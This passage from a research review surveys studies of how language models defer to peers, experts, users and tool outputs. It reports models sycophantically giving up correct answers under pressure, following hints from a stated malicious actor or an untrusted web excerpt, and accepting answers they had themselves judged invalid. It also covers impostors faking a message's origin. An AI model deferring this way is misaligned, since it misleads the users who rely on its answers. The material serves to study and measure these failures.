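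The yield was 75.8% with the named jury, 81.0% with the anonymous jury and 35.8% with the anonymous perspectives. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the closing line accounts for most of the effect and that names add nothing. This holds for Llama with strong arguments, but when the arguments were deliberately weak, names lowered the yield from 45.5% to 30.3%. Unlike the anonymous prompts, the named prompt also reveals that the sources are AI models and repeats the wrong letter before each argument.

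The paper's appendix shows that other model families respond to names differently. In the table, "base" means a model trained only to predict text, and "instruct" means the same model after further training to be an assistant. The last column is for a jury placed in the model's own earlier turns of the conversation.

| Model | Version | Named jury | Anonymous jury | Jury in the model's own turns |
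|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 75.9% | 90.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 75.8% | 81.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 58.2% | 73.5% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Instruct | 87.2% | 56.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | 56.5% | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruct | 15.2% | 24.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 4.8% | 7.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct | 8.3% | 10.7% | 43.2% |

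Names raised the Mistral assistant's yield by 30 points but lowered or barely changed the yield of the other three assistants. Each row uses only the questions that model was sure of, so small differences between rows mean little, but a 30-point gap within a row is too large to ignore. The finding that names add nothing therefore does not hold for every model.

The last column describes another kind of source label, the marks that chat software adds to show whether each message comes from the user, the assistant or a tool. These marks enter the prompt even if no sentence mentions a source. Moving the jury from the user's message to the assistant's own turns raised Llama's yield from 75.8% to 97.8%, and presenting it as a tool result had the same effect. With weak arguments, yield rose more, from 30.3% to 93.0% in the assistant's turns and 99.8% as a tool result.

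The researchers also varied the closing line after the anonymous arguments. The yield was 71.8% when the line said "experts agree" on the answer, 69.8% when it just stated that the answer was correct, and 40.3% when it credited the answer to "another AI model". In this setting, the word "expert" added almost nothing to an unattributed claim, while naming a single AI as the source weakened it considerably.

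### Where in the network the answer changes

Kumarappan and Mujoo located the change with activation patching. They ran the question alone and saved the model's internal state at each layer, at the position just before the answer. They then ran the question with the named jury, replaced the state at one layer with the saved one, and let the model continue. If the probability of the right answer recovers, the jury's harmful effect had arisen by that layer, and later layers do not reintroduce it.

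Replacing the state at layers 10 to 12 made no difference, because later layers attend to the jury's text again. Recovery began at layer 14, and replacing the state from layer 18 onward restored about 97% of the lost probability. So the jury takes effect between layers 14 and 18. Within this window, replacing only the output of the attention heads restored much of the probability, while replacing only the output of the MLPs, which process each position separately, had no measurable effect. The window was the same in Mistral.

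Wang and colleagues placed the effect of a user's opinion at roughly the same depth. In their Llama model, the preference for the user's wrong answer emerged around layers 16 to 19. This depth may not be specific to deference. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's control runs without a jury, a simple classifier could read the chosen answer from the model's state with 41% accuracy at layer 14 and 80% at layer 19. The model normally settles on an answer in these layers, so any outside influence on the answer would be likely to show up there.

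The researchers similarly argue that pressure suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a separate circuit for agreeing with others. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal state into thousands of separate features, and reset the 100 features the jury had changed most. Restoring features the jury had suppressed cut the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 points, while resetting features it had activated cut it by 2.3. Some of the activated features responded to named models, so the network seems to represent the names without giving them much weight.

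This test used only 50 questions and explains only part of the effect. Resetting both kinds of feature together raised the probability of the right answer by just 3.5 points, and most of the freed probability went to the other wrong answers.

When the jurors' answers were in the user's message, replacing one of the three wrong jurors with one who argued for the right answer cut the yield rate from 75.8% to 5.3%. A juror who stated the right answer without arguing for it was nearly as effective. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one correct dissenter did not help on average, but their majority never announced that it was unanimous. Here a dissenter presumably also removes the claim that everyone agrees, which raised the yield rate by 45 points on its own.

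### Three candidate origins

Three main stages of training may explain why models respond to sources. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human text. Experts in that text are usually right, so a model that predicts it well should predict that a professor's answer is correct. The second is instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of helpful replies and rewards it for using what the prompt contains. The third is preference training, which rewards answers that people like, and people may like agreement.

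Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that the second and third stages of training reward models for deferring to context, and that this deference could extend to claims about what experts think. Sun and colleagues add that human raters also trust labels and may pass this habit on to models through preference training. Neither study can test its suggestion, because neither compares a model before and after these stages. Sun and colleagues describe one of their Qwen models as a base version, but the checkpoint they link to is a post-trained release.

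If models learn their response to source labels from human text, base models should already show it. If they learn it from instruction tuning or preference training, it should be absent or much weaker in base models and appear when that stage begins.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's results for base models favour the first explanation. On questions that both versions of a model answered confidently, the base version gave way at least as often as the assistant version in 10 of 12 comparisons. Post-training reduced how often Qwen yielded to a jury in its own turns from 92.0% to 37.9%. But these comparisons test pressure from a unanimous group, not whether base models prefer one source to another.

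How much a model yields also depends on how confident it was in its answer, and assistants tend to be more confident than base models. The 80% probability requirement doesn't remove this difference, because a model at 81% and one at 99.9% both pass, and the second is far harder to sway.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, deal with both problems. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and placed a claim about the answer before each multiple-choice question. The claimed source could be the user, a stranger, or a professor who specialises in the topic, and some sources admitted to being wrong almost every time. From the model's probabilities they computed

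gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The push is the same kind of quantity as the log-odds shift that Bajaj and Tiganj measured for Llama. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5, while its assistant version has a gap of 4 and the claim pushes it by 3. Only the base model switches, although the claim moved the assistant twice as far. Counting only changed answers would make post-training appear to have reduced the model's sensitivity to the claim.

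Yao and colleagues found that every base model ranked sources in the same order as the assistants trained from it. A professor moved base models more than an unreliable source did. Post-training changed the size of these effects and made the models firmer, but did not create the ranking. This is the most direct evidence that sensitivity to source labels comes from pretraining.

Yao and colleagues found that giving way in conversation has a different origin, in post-training. When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it held them. Some of these checkpoints had been through instruction tuning but not yet preference training, so the behaviour does not require preference training. When the objection also named another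 answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues read this as compliance, since a model that was weighing evidence would defend its firmest answers more.

Distinguishing these two behaviours helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yao and colleagues cite 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, in which large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and a 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, which concluded that base models "barely cave". Some researchers tested claims in the prompt, others tested objections in conversation, and many counted only changed answers.

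Post-training can also strengthen a mechanism formed in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads involved in agreeing with an opinion in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The ten strongest early heads in the instruct version had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base version. This fits Yao and colleagues' account, in which a model can become firmer while a claim's influence on it also changes.

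The evidence that label sensitivity arises in pretraining does not show which feature of the text is responsible. Experts may be right more often in the training data, or words like "professor" may simply appear more often near confident statements. Some pretraining data may also contain chatbot conversations, so even a base model may show some influence from the later stages. None of these studies changed the training text. Researchers could test the explanation directly by pretraining small models on text in which professors are wrong as often as strangers and checking whether the ranking disappears. The later stages are easier to manipulate. For example, the next section covers an experiment that trains a model with a reward for following hints.

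## Whether deference follows the reliability of the source

Yao and colleagues found that even base models give more weight to a professor than to a source that is wrong almost every time. That ranking is sensible, which is a reason not to assume that label effects are biases. If a label indicates how often a source is right, ignoring it discards evidence. Changing an answer when the label changes may then be good reasoning, and it is an error only when the change doesn't match what the source's reliability justifies. Judging this requires a standard for how much a source of known accuracy should change a model's answer.

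### How far a source should move an answer

Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability r. When it is wrong, it picks each of the three wrong options equally often. If B is right, the source names B with probability r. If another option is right, it names B with probability (1 − r)/3. When the source names B, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B by the ratio of these two probabilities, so

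shift in the log-odds of B = log(3r / (1 − r))

The shift is zero at r = 25%, because a source that does no better than random guessing provides no information. Below 25% the shift is negative, so the source's choice of B is evidence against B. On a yes/no question, the shift is log(r / (1 − r)), which is zero at 50%.

Suppose a model is 70% sure of A, gives 10% to each of the other three options, and learns that the source chose B. With r = 90%, the ratio is 27, so B's weight rises from 0.10 to 2.70 while the other three options still add up to 0.90. B ends up with 2.70 / 3.60, or 75%, and the model should switch to B. With r = 60%, the ratio is 4.5, so B's weight rises to 0.45 and A keeps 0.70 / 1.35, or 52%. The model should keep its answer but be less confident.

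The switching point in this example is r = 70%, the same as the model's confidence in A. Whenever a model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other options, it should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that gives each option 25% should follow any source that is more accurate than chance.

The formula assumes that the source spreads its errors evenly across the wrong answers, which is often false when the source is another language model that tends to make the same mistakes. If the 60% source chooses B in 80% of its errors, its choice of B multiplies the odds that B is correct by 0.6 / 0.32, or about 1.9, instead of 4.5.

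The log-odds shifts from several agreeing sources add up in full only if the sources are independent. Bajaj and Tiganj measured how far Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds shifted when nine peers gave it a wrong yes/no answer. If the peers were independent, modest accuracies of about 71% for each expert, 60% for each LLM and 56% for each friend would justify those shifts. But if the nine experts had copied one another, they would count as a single source, which would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. The prompt doesn't state whether the peers consulted each other, so we can't conclude from the size of the shifts alone that Llama overreacted.

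### Advice from a professor and from a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared the rule with the behaviour of small reasoning models (2 to 3 billion parameters). They added a hint to multiple-choice exam questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", or the same sentence about "my friend" or "my dog". They chose the hinted option regardless of whether it was right. For each question, the model reasoned and answered up to 500 times with the hint and 500 times without it, and they compared how often it picked the hinted option.

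The responses look Bayesian in form. On average, a source adds about the same amount to the hinted option's log-odds whether the model starts at 10% or 90% on that option, and the other options roughly keep their relative proportions. The sizes of the shifts are harder to justify. A professor's choice raised the log-odds by 3.86 in Qwen 3.5 2B, and a dog's choice raised them by 2.40. Under Bayes' rule, those shifts would be correct if the professor were right 94% of the time and the dog 79%, but a real dog would be right on about a quarter of the questions. Gemma 4 E2B responded as if the professor were right 91% of the time and the dog 73%. A friend had about as much influence as the dog.

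Much of the variation in deference came from the question rather than the source. A model tended to follow the friend more readily on the same questions where it followed the dog more readily, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. When Guo and colleagues predicted the response to one source from the responses to the other two, the error was about a quarter to a third as large as when they used only the source's average influence. A single source of fixed accuracy should produce the same shift on every question. A professor's expertise may reasonably vary by subject, but that can't explain why the models also followed the dog more on the same questions.

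The researchers then stated the source's accuracy in the prompt. They described an independent predictor that is correct with a given probability and otherwise chooses uniformly among the three wrong options, as the formula assumes. The table shows the average shift toward the predictor's choice.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under the rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
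| 1% | −3.50 | 2.83 | 1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Qwen shifts by almost exactly the right amount when the source's stated accuracy is 95%, but by much too much when it is 50% or lower. Gemma's shift barely depends on the stated accuracy, so it is too large for poor sources and too small for good ones. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the correct shift grows by 5.89, Qwen's by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Both models also moved toward a predictor described as never right.

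The comparison is imperfect because it treats the frequency of a model's answers as its degree of belief, and because a reader might doubt that anyone would pass on a prediction known to be worthless. But neither point explains a positive shift at 0% accuracy. The models can treat advice as evidence against an option when the wording makes this explicit. When a professor thought the answer was "not (X)", Qwen moved away from X by 3.1 and Gemma by 1.5. They did not infer from a source's low accuracy that its advice was evidence against an option.

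Warning the models about a source only partly stopped them from deferring to it. When "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" suggested the option, both models still moved toward it by about 0.44 on average, although the shifts varied widely and many were negative. In its reasoning, the model sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction to follow and sometimes rejected the option because of the stated intent. In another test, the hint appeared in a mock web excerpt with a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The warning cut the shifts by 1 to 2 units, but shifts of 1.0 to 2.1 remained.

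### Training that rewards following hints

To explain why a worthless source would have any pull, Guo and colleagues consider training that rewards a model for picking the hinted answer. Suppose each such choice earns a reward R, and the training charges a penalty of weight β for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The best policy under these terms adds R/β to the log-odds of the hinted answer, whoever gave the hint. However, the training also changes the answers to prompts without hints, so the shift observed in the finished model has three parts:

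final shift = A + B − C

Here A is the shift the hint caused before this training, B is the change the training makes to answers with a hint, and C is the change it makes to answers without one.

The researchers could not access the training history of their language models, so they trained a tiny network on 800 artificial questions. It first learned to respond correctly to two sources, one uninformative and one right about 47.5% of the time, which justify shifts of 0 and 1 respectively. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either source. This made it shift substantially toward the uninformative source and still further toward the informative one, much as the language models did with the dog and the professor.

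This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that later training changes the size of source effects but not their ranking. But an equal reward raises the response to every source by about the same amount, so it should not change the gap between good and bad sources. It can explain why the shift at 25% is positive, but not why Qwen's and Gemma's shifts grow so little as the stated accuracy rises. The researchers also chose which stage of training to analyse because its curves resembled the language models', so the resemblance is weak evidence. They present the reward only as one candidate mechanism.

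The models may also be too small to use a stated accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, including Qwen3.5-2B, by swapping the track records of two conflicting sources. Only about a fifth of Qwen3.5-2B's replies were valid, and it scored zero at naming the more reliable source. Most of the larger models named that source almost every time but differed in how much they used the information. Swapping the records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 6 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, Grok 4.3's by 73 and Kimi-K2.6's by 88. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 100 points, which is the best result if nothing else favours either source, because a model should then always choose the one with the better record.

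Models that responded weakly to one kind of evidence could respond strongly to another. GPT-5.4's response shifted by 70 points depending on whether two reports came from independent evidence, which a careful reader should also consider. Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompt, first organising the evidence into a structured record and then adding a principle for weighing it. Adding the principle raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, but produced no comparable change in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

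### The reader's own competence

Under the Bayesian rule, the same source should change one reader's answer and not another's, depending on how sure each reader is. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, derived a similar result for models that don't follow the rule. Let G be a model's accuracy on some set of questions when it answers alone, P⁺ its accuracy when it sees a correct answer first, and P⁻ its accuracy when it sees a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with the source is rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻. As long as correct answers help more than wrong ones, the source improves accuracy when

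r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

This is the same kind of calculation as Tang and Lin's break-even ratio, but it solves for the source's reliability. Suppose a model scores 90% alone on easy questions, 98% after seeing a correct answer and 50% after seeing a wrong one. The source must be right more than 83% of the time to help. On hard questions, with scores of 20%, 90% and 10%, it must be right more than 12.5% of the time. A source with 60% accuracy would raise the model's score from 20% to 58% on the hard questions and lower it from 90% to 79% on the easy ones.

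A rule based only on the source must either consult this source on both sets of questions or ignore it on both. Either way, it loses accuracy that a rule that also accounted for the model's competence would keep. Kawada and Kellis prove that this holds whenever the threshold lies below the source's reliability r at one level of competence and above it at another, assuming that the model reacts to a shown answer in the same way however reliable the source is. An ideal Bayesian reader who knew r would never lose accuracy on average by consulting a source. The losses come from models that follow the source too readily when they could have answered correctly themselves.

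The main experiments use multi-step arithmetic, such as 4 × 28 + 15, with nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers estimated each model's competence on each problem from 48 unaided attempts, then showed it a candidate answer. On problems the models almost never solved, a wrong answer close to the right one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it put them in the right range. On problems they could solve, a close wrong answer cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% at one level of competence, and from 100% to 40.8% at another.

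The reliability that a source needed rose steeply with the reader's competence. Within the range of competence studied, this threshold's lowest value was below zero in every model, and its highest was at least 0.95 in eight of the nine. Kawada and Kellis write that all nine reached 0.95, but their table gives 0.68 for Qwen3-14B. With a source that was 80% reliable, always consulting it lost at most 9.5 points compared with the ideal rule, while never consulting it lost 18 to 35 points. A simple rule of trusting good sources is therefore tolerable, and the reader's competence matters most when the source is mediocre.

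Part of the problem is that models discount their own initial judgment. The researchers describe a model's final probabilities with the formula

final probability of an answer ∝ (initial probability)^w × effect of the evidence

A Bayesian reader has w = 1, while the nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65. In the earlier example, w = 0.4 shrinks the model's initial preference for A over B from 7:1 to about 2.2:1 before the model takes the source into account. If a source with 60% accuracy then chooses B, the model puts B at 52% and A at 25%, so it switches when it should have kept A.

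The value of w also depended on where the answer appeared to come from. In all nine models, it was lower when the candidate answer was presented as a tool's output than when the user stated it, and the models adopted wrong answers more often from a tool. When the answer came in the user's message, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" by a median of 17.6 points. Some preference is reasonable because a calculator is usually more reliable at arithmetic than a person, but the model has only the user's claim that a calculator was used.

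Models also did not always use their own ability to check answers. In one task, the answer had to satisfy a long list of true/false conditions, which made it hard to find but easy to check. All twelve models tested adopted supplied answers that broke at least one condition, in 93% to 100% of trials. When asked separately to judge those answers, with room to show their working, eleven of the models called at least 90% of them invalid, yet they still adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected.

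The separate check contained only invalid answers, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. But when the researchers asked about individual conditions, with both valid and invalid cases, eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100%. Models also seldom used the chance to work before answering. In two scientific domains, ten of the twelve used a median of at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens allowed. Gemma-4-31B was the exception, and it adopted 45% of wrong answers in the third of its replies with the least working and 21% in the third with the most.

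### Answers the model knows and answers it can't check

A model may follow a wrong source because it gives up a correct answer or because it had no good answer to begin with. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) call the first case a flip and the second deference. They tested eight current models, with reasoning turned off, in conversations where the model answered a question and the user then pushed a wrong answer for three turns.

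Their logic puzzles varied how hard the user's claim was to check. If a user insisted that the Dane owns the dog, for instance, one clue might rule this out, or several might have to be combined. Each matched pair of questions used the same puzzle and clues, but refuting the user's answer took one clue for one question and at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 for the other. At the end of the conversation, models had adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of cases for ordinary facts, 6.4% for puzzle questions that needed one clue, and 29.7% for those that needed many.

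The researchers classified each hard puzzle question using the model's first answers to it in the other conversations. They counted a question as one the model could solve if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as one it couldn't solve if at most 20% were. Models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations on questions they could solve and 35.5% on questions they couldn't.

Every pushed answer was wrong, so none of these concessions helped. But a model that can't solve a puzzle can't tell that the pushed answer is wrong, and under the Bayesian rule a reader with no good answer of its own should follow even a fairly weak source. The 35.5% may therefore be reasonable deference. The 3.5% is harder to defend, because a model that is usually right should change its answer only for a very reliable source. When Yang and colleagues retested two models with maximum reasoning, the models'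 concession rates on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. Letting the model work out its own answer is the better remedy for this kind of deference, because the model then needs the source less.

The low rate of flips seems to conflict with the arithmetic results, in which wrong answers greatly reduced accuracy on problems the models could solve. One likely reason is that Kawada and Kellis supplied the wrong answer along with the problem, while Yang and colleagues let the model answer first and left that answer in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is much less likely to change its answer when it can see that answer. The first two studies also tested different models.

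The pressure comes from users, so the figures may include sycophancy and don't apply directly to pressure from peers. How users argued made little difference. Plain repetition led models to adopt the user's position in 15.0% of conversations across all question types, slightly more often than the group of eight fallacies that included an appeal to authority.

### Statistics that can't be right

A message can also contain evidence about its own reliability. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) placed six models in a simulated workplace thread where four sources gave conflicting estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model had to give a single estimate. They varied how one source presented its claim and scored its influence from 0, when the model matched the average of the others, to 1, when it matched that source. For example, if an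 analyst says 49% and the others average 82%, an estimate of 53% scores 0.88.

Some versions of the claim included impossible statistics. For example, one analyst reported a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03% with a sample of 2,400. With that sample size, the interval should be about 4 points wide, roughly 65 times wider than the one reported. When the source disagreed with everyone else, neither a bare claim nor one with jargon from the wrong field had much influence. A plausible description of the method had a large effect. Adding valid statistics increased the effect further, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much.

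The same models often recognised the problem when they saw the claim alone and were asked for a statistical review. In the customer-retention scenario, they identified the specific flaw 95% to 100% of the time. In a marketing scenario, they found it at most 23% of the time, so the failure there is partly a lack of knowledge. The review prompt told models to look for faults, and they also criticised every valid claim, so these results don't show that they would notice the flaw unprompted.

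Even when a model noticed the flaw within the thread, it often followed the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow interval "suspicious" in its reasoning and then estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's figure. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the statistic in 12% to 29% of cases and usually endorsed the source anyway.

Pradhan and Goley also tried instructions to verify the statistics, including a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. They conclude that these prompts produced blanket scepticism, because trust in valid statistics fell too. With the checklist, however, two models lost much more trust in impossible statistics than in valid ones. The influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell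 from 0.48 to 0.26, and that of valid ones from 0.58 to 0.54. The checklist is unrealistic, since nobody knows the errors in advance, but it shows that some models can tell impossible statistics from valid ones when prompted.

This experiment shows that writing like an analyst can earn trust that the numbers don't support. It isn't a label swap, because no one claimed a new title. The result is consistent with Mammen and colleagues' finding that a direction derived from expert writing style also changed the response to a bare title.

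### Judging the argument or the speaker

All of this assumes that a reader should take the source into account to some extent. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) disputes that ignoring sources is the neutral choice and distinguishes two positions. On the Platonic position, a system should judge an argument only on its logic and evidence and treat the speaker as a distraction. On the Liberal position, a system may consider the speaker under explicit norms that it must apply equally to every side.

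Loi accepts source independence for claims that a reader can inspect directly. But most of what AI systems read is testimony, and who gives testimony is part of the evidence. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax is arguing against its expected interests, so there may be more reason to take its claim seriously than the same text from an environmental group.

The case for explicit norms comes from how models use sources now. In a preregistered study, Loi had chat models rate the strength of the same political arguments attributed to different groups. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. Its ratings of a civil-rights argument were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.72. A general preference for one group would have produced the same gap for both arguments, so the ratings depend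 on the combination of source and content, as did those Germani and Spitale collected for Chinese authors.

In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to unexpected sources in opposite ways. It raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument came from Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit. It took his change of mind as a sign that the case was strong. But it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the source was a Social Democrat, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. It endorsed judging arguments regardless of who makes them in some conversations and considering the source in others. The audit had 26 runs, and one conversation usually covered several sources, so Loi treats the results as a source of hypotheses.

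Loi objects mainly to mixing up whether a politician would plausibly say something, whether that politician is credible, and whether the argument is strong. These questions can have different answers, and doubt about authorship shouldn't lower the score for logic.

The Liberal position fits answer-only disagreement better, since a peer who gives only an answer letter leaves nothing to judge but the source. But the Platonic position is better for Haverals and Martin's lipogram, because any reader could count the forbidden letters. Most messages between agents fall between these cases, and the source should matter less when the reader can check more of the message.

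The Liberal position also has a weakness in agent systems. An argument against one's own interests is persuasive only if its supposed author really made it, and anyone who can write into a prompt can invent the author. Kawada and Kellis show formally that a model can't recover the true origin of a message from text that an impostor could also have written. An impostor can therefore exploit any extra trust the model gives to a claimed origin. A model that follows a norm about weighing sources is only weighing claims of authorship unless the origin is verified outside the text, for example with a cryptographic code, as Kawada and Kellis recommend.

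### When a label effect counts as reasoning

A Bayesian reader and a reader that simply trusts impressive titles would both change some answers when "a friend" becomes "a domain expert", so a label effect doesn't show which kind of reader a model is. Accuracy doesn't show this either, because the experimenter decides how often the source is right. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, the experts were right half the time, and a model that trusted them as much as real experts deserve would have lost accuracy. Finding no label effect is also inconclusive, because a model that doesn't respond to the strength of an authority, as in YS's study, may be resisting social pressure or overlooking evidence.

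To test whether a model reasons about a source's reliability, an experiment has to vary that reliability. The model should defer less as the source's stated accuracy falls, ignore the source when its accuracy is at chance, and move away from its answers when accuracy is below chance. It should also change its own answer less often when it has good grounds for it. The two models in the stated-accuracy test did not move away from sources with below-chance accuracy, and the arithmetic models gave their own judgment too little weight. Tang and Lin's reliability cues moved most models in the expected direction, though the caveat often had too large an effect.

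GPT-6 Sol gives the best evidence of reasoning from a source's reliability, since it chose the source with the better track record every time. But choosing between two sources requires only ranking them correctly, so it doesn't show how much further the model would move from its own answer for a source that is right 90% of the time than for one that is right 60% of the time. Guo and colleagues limited their test to small models because it needs hundreds of answers per question. Running it on a frontier model, with source accuracies from below chance to near certainty, would show whether the model moves by the right amount as well as ranking sources correctly.

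## Model names in agent pipelines and the effect of removing them

The remedies covered so far leave the source label in the prompt and try to change how a model uses it. They include Tang and Lin's evidence gate, reasoning before answering, and subtracting an expertise direction from the model's internal state. A developer who controls the prompt can instead delete the label, which removes any bias it caused but also any true information it gave about the source.

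### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested removing source labels in multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. (This is a different Choi from the one whose team gave agents titles such as "Judge" and "Mentor".) In the main experiments, five copies of one model debated, and each read its own previous answer and one peer's.

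The standard prompt introduces the agent's own text with "This was your most recent opinion" and presents the peer's text as the opinion of other agents. The anonymised prompt lists both texts as numbered opinions from agents, in random order. Neither prompt names a model, so the experiment measures the effect of the labels "yours" and "another agent's".

Choi and colleagues count only the cases in which the agent and its peer had disagreed:

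conformity = P(new answer = peer's previous answer | they disagreed)

obstinacy = P(new answer = own previous answer | they disagreed)

The two can add up to less than 1, because an agent may switch to a third answer. The gap is conformity minus obstinacy, and the identity bias coefficient compares the gap between the two prompts:

identity bias coefficient = gap with identities visible − gap with identities hidden

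On medical exam questions with identities shown, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 0.608. With identities hidden, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024. The coefficient is the difference between the two gaps, 0.584. A positive coefficient means that the labels push the agent toward its peer's answer, and a negative one toward its own earlier answer.

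The gap alone can't show bias, because an agent may have good reasons to prefer one answer. Choi and colleagues model an agent as holding some weight of belief in each option. Reading the two answers adds w_peer to the peer's option and w_self to the agent's own, so

gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total weight

Suppose an agent starts with 3 units of belief in its own answer, 1 in its peer's and 1 in a third option. If the labels make it add 3 units to the peer's answer and 1 to its own, both answers end up with 4 of the 9 units, so the gap is zero and the agent appears to favor neither. With identities hidden, it adds 2 units to each answer, so its own has 5, the peer's has 3, and the gap is −0.22. The coefficient is the difference between the two gaps, 0.22, because the labels removed the agent's preference for its own answer.

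The table shows the coefficients for five models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the medical questions, a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and school math problems (GSM8K).

| Model | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
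| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Eighteen of the 20 coefficients are positive, but some are probably noise. When all the agents are copies of one model, an agent's own answer is another random draw from that model. An agent that can't tell which answer is its own should therefore keep it as often as it drops it, and the gap with identities hidden should average zero. The measured gaps ranged from −0.157 to 0.111, which gives a rough idea of the sampling error, and nine of the 20 coefficients are smaller than 0.157 in absolute value. The bias is clear for both Qwen models, and for Llama and GPT-OSS on two tasks each, while Mistral shows no consistent bias.

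The two prompts also differ in more than their labels. The standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, and it includes an instruction to respond "based on" the other agents' opinions, which a model could take as a hint to defer. Testing a labelled prompt with the answers in random order would show how much of the coefficient comes from position.

### Less bias with the same accuracy

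Hiding identities left accuracy largely unchanged in the three models that Choi and colleagues checked. They still argue that hiding them makes debate more trustworthy, because harmful revisions generally fell by a larger proportion than beneficial ones. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave up a right answer to a wrong peer 64.3% less often and accepted a correction from a right peer 14.9% less often.

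Comparing proportional reductions is misleading here, because the harmful rate usually starts much lower. Suppose in 100 pairs one agent is right and the other is wrong. With identities visible, 40 of the right agents switch to the wrong answer and 90 of the wrong agents switch to the right one, leaving 60 + 90 = 150 correct answers out of 200. With identities hidden, 20 and 70 switch, again leaving 80 + 70 = 150. Harmful revision halved and beneficial revision fell by only 22%, but the number of correct answers did not change.

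Choi and colleagues also prove that, within their model of debate, hiding identities can't systematically raise accuracy. In that model, all agents draw their answers from the same distribution, and removing a label adds no evidence about which answer is right. The model doesn't include argument quality, so real debates could differ from it, but the accuracy results are consistent with the proof.

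The bias grew in a second round of debate and shrank when the agents had different personas (from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5-32B). The effect of adding peers is unclear. According to the main text, the bias can compound with more peers, but in the appendix, Qwen2.5-7B's coefficient was lower on every benchmark with four disagreeing peers than with one.

### Model names in the TRUST pipeline

Working systems often include model names for record-keeping, whereas researchers choose every word of a debate prompt. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) traces these names through TRUST, a pipeline that scores political statements. Three agents, called the critical, balanced and charitable advocates, each score a statement from −2 to +2 on its argument, its respect for other people and its emotional appeal. A supervisor then combines the median scores into a grade from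 A to E. If the advocates' scores differ too much, they read one another's scores and reasoning in a second round and may revise their own.

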